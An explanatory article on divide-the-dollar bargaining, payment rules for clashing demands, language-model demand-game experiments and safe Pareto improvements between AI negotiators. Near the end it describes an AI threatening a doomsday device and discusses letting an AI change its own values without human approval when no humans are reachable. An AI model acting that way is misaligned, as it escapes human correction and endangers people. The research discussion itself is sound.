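People may favour equal shares because they like equality, or because they expect the other player to choose the equal split, which stands out. Thomas Schelling called an outcome that stands out in this way a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Experimenters separate the two explanations by changing only the labels on the options, since people are unlikely to prefer one label for its own sake, as *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* explains. Labels have a weak effect when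 interests conflict. In the bargaining games without communication in *Focal Points and Payoff Information*, cues unrelated to the payoffs did little to help players coordinate when they knew exactly what each option would pay. The cues helped more when players lacked that information, but still less than when interests did not conflict. Salience alone is therefore unlikely to explain why people tend towards equal shares.

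Communication helps more. In *The role of strategic uncertainty in games*, Feltovich and Swierzbinski (2011) used a demand game in which one player could opt out and take a payment elsewhere. In a second version, the players could first send non-binding messages, and in a third they could also propose and accept binding contracts. Each step raised efficiency and reduced how often players opted out or asked for less than they could have had. A count of incompatible demands would miss these two harmful effects of uncertainty.

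### Paying the lower demand first

Another approach is to change what happens when players fail to coordinate. The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor proposed several such changes in 1994. In the best known, players whose demands exceed the dollar are paid in order, starting with the lowest demand. If one player demands 70 cents and the other demands 60, the second gets 60 and the first gets the remaining 40. If the demands are equal, the players split the dollar equally.

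A player who asks for 50 cents always gets 50, because the other player either asks for more and is paid second, or asks for 50 or less, leaving at least 50. If the players ask for 70 and 60, the one who asked for 70 gets 40, but could have had 59 by asking for 59. The other could then have had 58 by asking for 58, and so on until both players get half.

With demands in whole cents, this reasoning works by elimination. Asking for less than 50 is always worse than asking for 50. Once those demands are eliminated, 100 is weakly dominated by 51, because it never does better and sometimes does worse. With 100 gone, the same is true of 99, and so on down to 52. This leaves 50 and 51, and every combination of the two pays each player 50 cents. Oddly, 50 is itself weakly dominated by 51 in the full game, since a player who asks for 51 gets at least 50 and sometimes the extra cent. Rachmilevitch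 (2016), in *Punishing greediness in Divide-the-dollar games*, shows that when players can demand any fraction of a cent, a demand for half is no longer weakly dominated, and half each is then the only Nash equilibrium.

Rachmilevitch mainly objects that the lowest-first rule can treat similarly greedy players very differently. If they demand 99 and 98 cents, they get 2 and 98. In Rachmilevitch's alternative, a player with the higher demand of z dollars gets λz/(1 + z) dollars, where λ is a number between 0 and 1, and the other player gets the rest. The lowest-first rule still applies whenever the rest would exceed the other player's demand. With λ = 1, demands of 99 and 98 cents yield 49.7 and 50.3. But a mild penalty also gives players less reason to limit their demands. For any λ below 1, equal demands are the only equilibrium. At λ = 1, there are also equilibria in which one or both players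 demand the whole dollar, though each still receives half.

### Other ways to handle excessive demands

*Divide-the-Dollar game revisited* (Anbarci, 2001) scales down each player's demand when the two demands exceed the dollar. If player 1 asks for x and player 2 for y, player 1 is in effect offering player 2 1 − x, which is a fraction (1 − x)/y of what player 2 wants. Player 1 then gets the same fraction of their own demand, x(1 − x)/y. By the same rule, player 2 gets y(1 − y)/x.

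Two steps lead to equal shares. First, any demand below one half earns less than a demand of one half, whatever the other player does, so both players ask for at least one half. Second, if their demands x and y then total more than the dollar, player 1 receives x(1 − x)/y, which is largest at x = 1/2. Each eliminated demand is strictly dominated, meaning that some other demand always does better. Of these schemes, this one requires the least reasoning from the players. *An implementation of the Nash bargaining solution by iterated strict dominance* (2020) extends it to general feasible sets, where it yields the Nash bargaining solution instead of equal payoffs.

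However, the formula destroys money. Demands of 70 and 60 cents yield about 35 and 34, and the remaining 31 cents are lost. It also does not protect a moderate player. Someone who asks for 50 cents and meets a demand of 70 gets about 36, while the greedier player gets 42, although the greedier player would have done better by asking for 50.

*Implementing egalitarianism in a class of Nash demand games* (Karagözoğlu and Rachmilevitch, 2018) describes another approach, a two-stage game by Brams and Taylor that gives players a second chance. If their demands total more than the dollar, each player either keeps their own demand or takes over the other's, and the ordinary rules then apply. If the demands were 70 and 50, the greedier player does best to take over the demand for 50, and both get half. If both asked for more than half, they get nothing whatever they choose. Eliminating weakly dominated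 strategies again leaves only equal division.

Cetemen and Karagözoğlu (2013), in *Implementing equal division with an ultimatum threat*, add a step for when the demands exceed a dollar. The player with the lower demand proposes how much of the excess each player gives up. If the demands are 70 and 60 cents, the proposer can ask the other player to give up the whole 30-cent excess. Refusing leaves both with nothing, so a player who cares only about money accepts 40 cents. Each player wants to be the proposer, so both lower their demands to half. This result relies on subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires each player's plan to be the best one at every stage and so excludes empty threats. It might fail with real people if the demands are 99 and 98 cents, because the responder would keep only 2 cents and may prefer to punish the proposer by refusing.

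Karagözoğlu and Rachmilevitch instead let the greedier player make a new demand, which is more likely to succeed if it is lower. A player who first demanded a share x of the dollar can choose any z between 1 − x and x, and the new division takes effect with probability (x − z)/(2x − 1). A player who first demanded 70 cents does best by revising to 35 cents, which succeeds 87.5% of the time. Both players demanding half is a subgame perfect equilibrium, but so is both demanding the whole dollar. In the second equilibrium, one player revises to 50 cents, which succeeds half the time, so each player expects only 25 cents.

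The table shows the average payoffs under the main rules when one player demands 70 cents and the other demands 60. It assumes that players in the two-stage games make the choices that earn them the most money.

| Rule | Player who asked for 70 | Player who asked for 60 | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Lower demand first | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Keep or take over the other's demand | 0 | 0 | 100 |
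| Anbarci's formula | 35.0 | 34.3 | 30.7 |
| Lower demander proposes how to share the excess | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Greedier player revises | 30.6 | 56.9 | 12.5 |

### Who would enforce such rules?

The modified rules need an enforcer to hold the dollar, collect the demands and pay according to the formula. The original game needs a stricter one. Two people who have asked for 105 cents between them would rather talk again than lose the dollar, so the enforcer must stop them from doing what both want. In a passage that Cetemen and Karagözoğlu quote, Brams and Taylor defend changing the rules partly on this ground. They argue that the threat to pay nothing is likely to be empty and that there are "softer" ways to encourage reasonable demands. When a rule pays out the whole dollar, the players cannot both gain by setting it aside, so the enforcer has to resist only the one who did badly. Anbarci's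 formula and the revision rule lack this advantage whenever they pay out less than the whole dollar.

Brams and Taylor call a rule reasonable if it meets five conditions. It must treat equal demands equally, never pay players more than they asked for, grant all demands when they total a dollar or less, and pay out the whole dollar when they total more. The fifth condition is that if everyone asks for more than an equal share, the highest demand earns no more than the lowest. Rachmilevitch (2021), in *Reasonable Nash demand games*, proves that under such a rule, eliminating weakly dominated strategies can never single out equal demands. Anbarci's formula can do so because it doesn't always pay out the whole dollar when demands exceed it.

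The condition of equal treatment also makes it unclear what these rules achieve, since an arbitrator who wants equal shares could simply order them. A player who expects 70 cents under the current custom would lose 20 cents by agreeing to the lowest-first rule, so the two players would probably argue about the rule instead of the dollar. The designers' partial answer is that the techniques carry over to harder problems. *Fair Division*, a 1996 book by Brams and Taylor, uses a second stage and the elimination of weakly dominated strategies to analyse a two-stage auction, where the right outcome is less obvious than an equal split.

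The rules are also hard to apply when the players' positions differ. Karagözoğlu and Rachmilevitch note that a higher demand is a sign of greed only if both players measure their payoffs on the same scale. Even when both payoffs are in dollars, the lowest-first rule doesn't account for what the players would have without a deal. Suppose player 1 would have 60 cents and player 2 would have 10. Both would gain if player 1 got 75 cents and player 2 got 25. But since the rule guarantees player 1 only 50 cents, and player 2 can undercut any higher demand, player 1 would do better to refuse to play.

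## Could AI systems make incompatible demands, and can the damage be limited?

Payment rules can prevent disagreement only where someone has the power to impose them. AI systems that bargain with each other may have no one to impose such rules, but they may be able to prove in advance how they will behave, which people mostly cannot do. For example, an AI could hand a negotiation to a second program whose instructions everyone can inspect and nobody can change.

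This ability could itself cause a clash. DiGiovanni wrote *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs. The agenda describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both lock in their demands during that delay, they have claimed 120% of the resource and neither can back down.

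### Why verifiable commitments may not help

Suppose one AI, B, can inspect another AI's commitment before making its own, and choose a demand that fits. An AI that looks first probably intends to adapt, so the other AI, A, has a reason to commit to demanding more from anyone who looks. If A demands 80% in that case, B gets 20% for certain by looking. If a clash loses them only the resource, demanding 60% without looking does better on average as long as it succeeds more than a third of the time. If a clash also destroys as much value as the resource is worth, the demand must succeed more than three quarters of the time. B may still think the odds are good enough to demand 60% without looking.

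B could instead commit without looking, but promise to lower its demand if the two demands are incompatible. A can then ask for more, knowing that B will give way. DiGiovanni points out that B may foresee this and prefer not to make the promise.

Programs that can read each other's code can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and betrays any other, both cooperate and neither gains by switching programs. Bargaining is harder because the players prefer different agreements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both players get nothing.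 Suppose each player expects the other's program to choose the other player's favourite slot, except against a program that never gives way. Each player's best reply is then to submit a program that never gives way, so both do and the meeting doesn't happen.

A and B might still make compatible demands if they reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as a guide to the other's. An AI that chose a fair demand could then expect the other to do the same. But two AIs that share a theory of rational choice can still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations, and any of these could lead them to different demands.

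Highly rational agents might learn to predict one another, from past behaviour or by imagining themselves in the other's place, roughly as populations in evolutionary models settle on conventions. But a record of small, routine bargains may be a poor guide to a single bargain with enormous stakes, and the other AI may have changed its own expectations since. Agents of similar design might predict each other well and still misjudge everyone else. And, as with B above, an agent that learns too much about its opponent before committing may get a worse deal. Intelligence and verifiable commitments therefore do not guarantee compatible demands, although clashes may still be rare.

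### How language models play

Language models have played demand games, though without any way to make binding commitments. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including a Nash demand game over 100 tokens. Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 tokens, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. When the models played each other, most average demands were between 32 and 51. Two models at the bottom of that range would leave 36 tokens unclaimed, while two at the top would exceed the total by only 2. This suggests the models lost more by asking for too little than by asking for too much. But averages can hide clashes. Two models that each alternate between 30 and 60 would both average 45, yet their demands would exceed the total whenever both asked for 60.

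The same models' cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, but the more cooperative models did not demand less. Developers therefore can't predict how a model will bargain from how cooperative it is elsewhere.

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the idea of shared reasoning. In it, 23 models played five rounds of divide-the-dollar in all 276 possible pairs, including each model with a copy of itself. After each round, the models saw each other's demands and reasoning. The paper also measured how similarly the two models in each pair represent the same texts internally, on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase from 0 to 1 corresponded to a rise in earnings of between 13.7% and 29.9%, depending on the texts. The actual scores covered a narrower range. On the texts with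 the largest effect, they ran from 0.106 to 0.92, which corresponds to a difference in earnings of about 24%.

Similar models earned more even when Potter and colleagues controlled for the gap between the two demands, so asking for similar amounts doesn't fully explain the effect. One might expect this, since two models that both ask for 60 cents get nothing. Similarity therefore seems to help, but higher earnings don't necessarily mean fewer clashes, because players also lose money when they ask for too little.

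Newer models have surpassed those used in both experiments. More importantly, the tested models had nothing real at stake and could adjust their demands from round to round. An AI that must commit to a single demand can't learn this way.

### A war without armies

Another approach is to accept that clashes may happen and make them less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country leaves the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts more than its own. Each representative can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. The table shows the payoffs in this Demand Game, with Aliceland's first.

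| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia: demand, armed | Bobbesia: refrain, armed | Bobbesia: demand, unarmed | Bobbesia: refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, armed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, armed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each armed option is better than either unarmed one whatever the other country does, so sensible representatives choose between the armed options. If both representatives demand the desert, their countries go to war.

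Players in Nash's game can demand any share, so there is a continuum of equilibria. In this Demand Game, each country has only two sensible choices, and there are two equilibria without randomisation, each with one country taking the desert. Conflict is also worse than in plain divide-the-dollar, where a clash leaves each player with zero, the same as they would get by conceding everything. Here, a country that yields gets 0 and a country at war gets −3.

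The game also has a symmetric mixed equilibrium. If the other country makes an armed demand with probability p, demanding yields −3p + 2(1 − p) on average and refraining yields 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 1/4. War then breaks out in 1/16 of plays, and each country's expected payoff is 0.75.

Oesterheld and Conitzer look for new instructions that would leave both countries at least as well off as the original ones, however the representatives would have played the original game. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). They do not assume that the representatives will play this equilibrium or any other.

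In their example, the countries tell their representatives to use only the unarmed options, but to value a clash between unarmed demands as if it were war. The representatives therefore face the same payoffs as in the armed game. If they would have gone to war, they now make incompatible demands without armies, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. If one country would have taken the desert, it still does. Each country's instructions apply only if the other gives matching ones, because a country that disarmed alone would get −5.

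In the mixed equilibrium, each country still demands the desert with probability 1/4. Both demand it in 1/16 of plays, and each country's payoff in those plays is now 4 higher, which raises its expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

The argument assumes that removing strictly dominated options does not change how the representatives play, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if relabelling the options and rescaling the payoffs turns one into the other. The second assumption is reasonable for representatives who care only about the payoffs they are given. It also has some support for people, because labels have only a weak effect in bargaining experiments, although people might find it hard to fear a pretend war as much as a real one.

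The pretence is essential, because without it, making war less destructive would leave both countries worse off. Suppose the countries reduced each side's loss from war from 3 to 1, and the representatives knew this. In the mixed equilibrium, each representative would then demand the desert half the time, war would break out in a quarter of plays, and each country's expected payoff would be only 0.5.

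DiGiovanni describes two related ideas for AI systems. With a surrogate goal, a developer or an AI makes its successor care about something previously unimportant, so that others threaten that instead of something that matters. The successor must be as likely to give in to the new kind of threat as to the old one, and the threatener must lose slightly less by carrying out the new one. With simulated conflict, the parties bargain as before but agree to accept the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. Single combat between champions, which could settle a dispute without a battle, is a historical precedent.

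### Comparing games without predicting them

The same reasoning can show that one game is better than another even when nobody knows how people will play them. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, illustrate this with three versions of Chicken, in which each of two drivers wants the other to swerve. The second version removes a dominated option from the first, and the third replaces every payoff x in the second with 2x + 4. Since 2x + 4 is greater than x for any payoff above −4, both drivers do better in the third version than in the first, regardless of who would have swerved. Someone choosing the game on the drivers' behalf should therefore choose the third.

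If people may assume anything about how the outcomes of different games correspond, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the problem becomes tractable when the assumptions are "max-closed". This means the outcomes within each game can be ranked so that, whenever a corresponds to b and a′ to b′, the higher of a and a′ also corresponds to the higher of b and b′. Chaining correspondences together, as in the Chicken example, then finds every safe improvement that the assumptions imply, in polynomial time. The two assumptions behind the Demand Game are max-closed.

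The method could also help designers of payment rules sometimes show that one rule is better than another without knowing which equilibrium the players would reach under either.

### Renegotiation and the Pareto meet minimum

Players can change what happens after their demands clash instead of giving their representatives a different game. DiGiovanni and colleagues do this with renegotiation programs. Each contains a default program that makes the demands the player would have made anyway. If the other player's program does not renegotiate, the program uses its default. If both programs renegotiate and their defaults would produce a wasteful outcome, each proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both players. If the proposals match, the programs adopt that outcome. Otherwise, they keep the original one.

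In an example from DiGiovanni, two AIs, A and B, negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands half of the influence over those values, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands but can agree that, if the talks fail, each will try to seize control without using the device, which makes the resulting conflict less destructive.

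The proposals have to match, so the players could end up bargaining over which improvement to adopt. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program list many acceptable outcomes and adjust its list to the other program. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

In the meeting example, each player's lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is 1, which they get by meeting at the other's favourite time. The Pareto meet minimum is the pair of these lowest payoffs, here (1, 1). Player 1 can safely list the outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. Listing these gives player 2 no reason to bargain harder, because player 2 could have had as much by giving in completely. If player 2 makes the corresponding list, the lists overlap at (1, 1), and the players meet at the third slot instead of not at all.

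Under certain assumptions about beliefs, every player expects to do at least as well by adding such outcomes to their list. Each player must believe that the others will not punish renegotiation, so that if an attempt fails, the other program acts as it would have against the default. They must also believe that the others will not bargain harder in response to the longer list. If everyone adds these outcomes, nobody gets less than the Pareto meet minimum. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, add that the players must commit independently and that everyone must be able to trust the commitments. In the shorter 2025 version of the original paper, DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly readable source code is an idealisation.

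The guarantee doesn't help in plain divide-the-dollar. One efficient outcome gives player 1 the whole dollar and another gives it all to player 2, so each player's lowest payoff from an efficient outcome is zero. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (0, 0), the same payoffs they get if both demand 60 cents.

The guarantee becomes valuable when conflict is worse than yielding. If a clash also costs each player 50 cents, the guarantee raises their payoffs from −50 cents to at least zero. In the armed part of the Demand Game, it replaces war's −3 with at least 0, which would raise the expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium from 0.75 to about 0.94. The unarmed version has a higher expected payoff of 1, but the countries must agree on that particular change. The guarantee also depends on how bad total surrender would be. If we include the outcomes where an unarmed country faces an armed one,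 the lowest efficient payoff is −5, and the guarantee no longer rules out war.

The players cannot count on doing better than this minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in bargaining problems, some beliefs that meet the paper's assumptions lead players to gain almost nothing beyond it, even after many rounds of renegotiation. Each player makes only tiny concessions because they expect the other to offer nearly everything in the last round.

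### Would bargainers adopt an improvement?

An SPI makes both sides better off than their original strategies would, but those strategies may change once both sides know that an SPI is available. If conflict will do less harm, each may demand more, just as people with insurance may take less care. DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that could prevent this. "Participation independence" means that an AI makes the same demands whether or not its opponent takes part in the SPI. "Foreknowledge independence" means that it makes the same demands as it would have if it had known beforehand that the opponent would not take part. An AI that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition but fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of an SPI. Researchers have not settled whether the first condition is enough.

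An opponent might also refuse the SPI and bargain harder against anyone who accepts it. The proposed answer is to withhold the better fallback from opponents who do this. This works only if the AIs can verify how each would have behaved in other circumstances. They may instead judge each other by crude signs, such as whether an opponent uses SPIs at all. DiGiovanni also acknowledges that the 2024 renegotiation procedure invites exploitation, because it offers a fallback to any program of the right general type, even an aggressive one. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, but the researchers have yet to confirm it formally.

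The two sides may also insist on different improvements. In an example from Macé and colleagues, two parties would rather hold a lottery for a territory than fight over it. One accepts only a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning the war, while the other accepts only even odds. Unless they agree, they fight. The Pareto meet minimum limits the damage without requiring them to agree on a lottery, but any gains beyond it remain in dispute.

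Finally, early commitments may rule out improvements. Suppose that, as a precaution, a developer forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests letting the AI adopt one without approval when it cannot reach any humans. This exception might add little risk, but the AI would have to judge correctly when it applies.

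DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but is not certain enough to leave the matter alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to test when current models endorse commitments that would exclude SPIs, and to give developers a checklist of practices to avoid. Its researchers have found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs. The order in which an AI makes its decisions may also matter. If it adopts a surrogate goal before choosing its demands, it has a reason to keep them moderate, because it would lose something if others carried out threats against that goal. If it chooses its demands first, it lacks that reason, and its opponents may refuse to take part.
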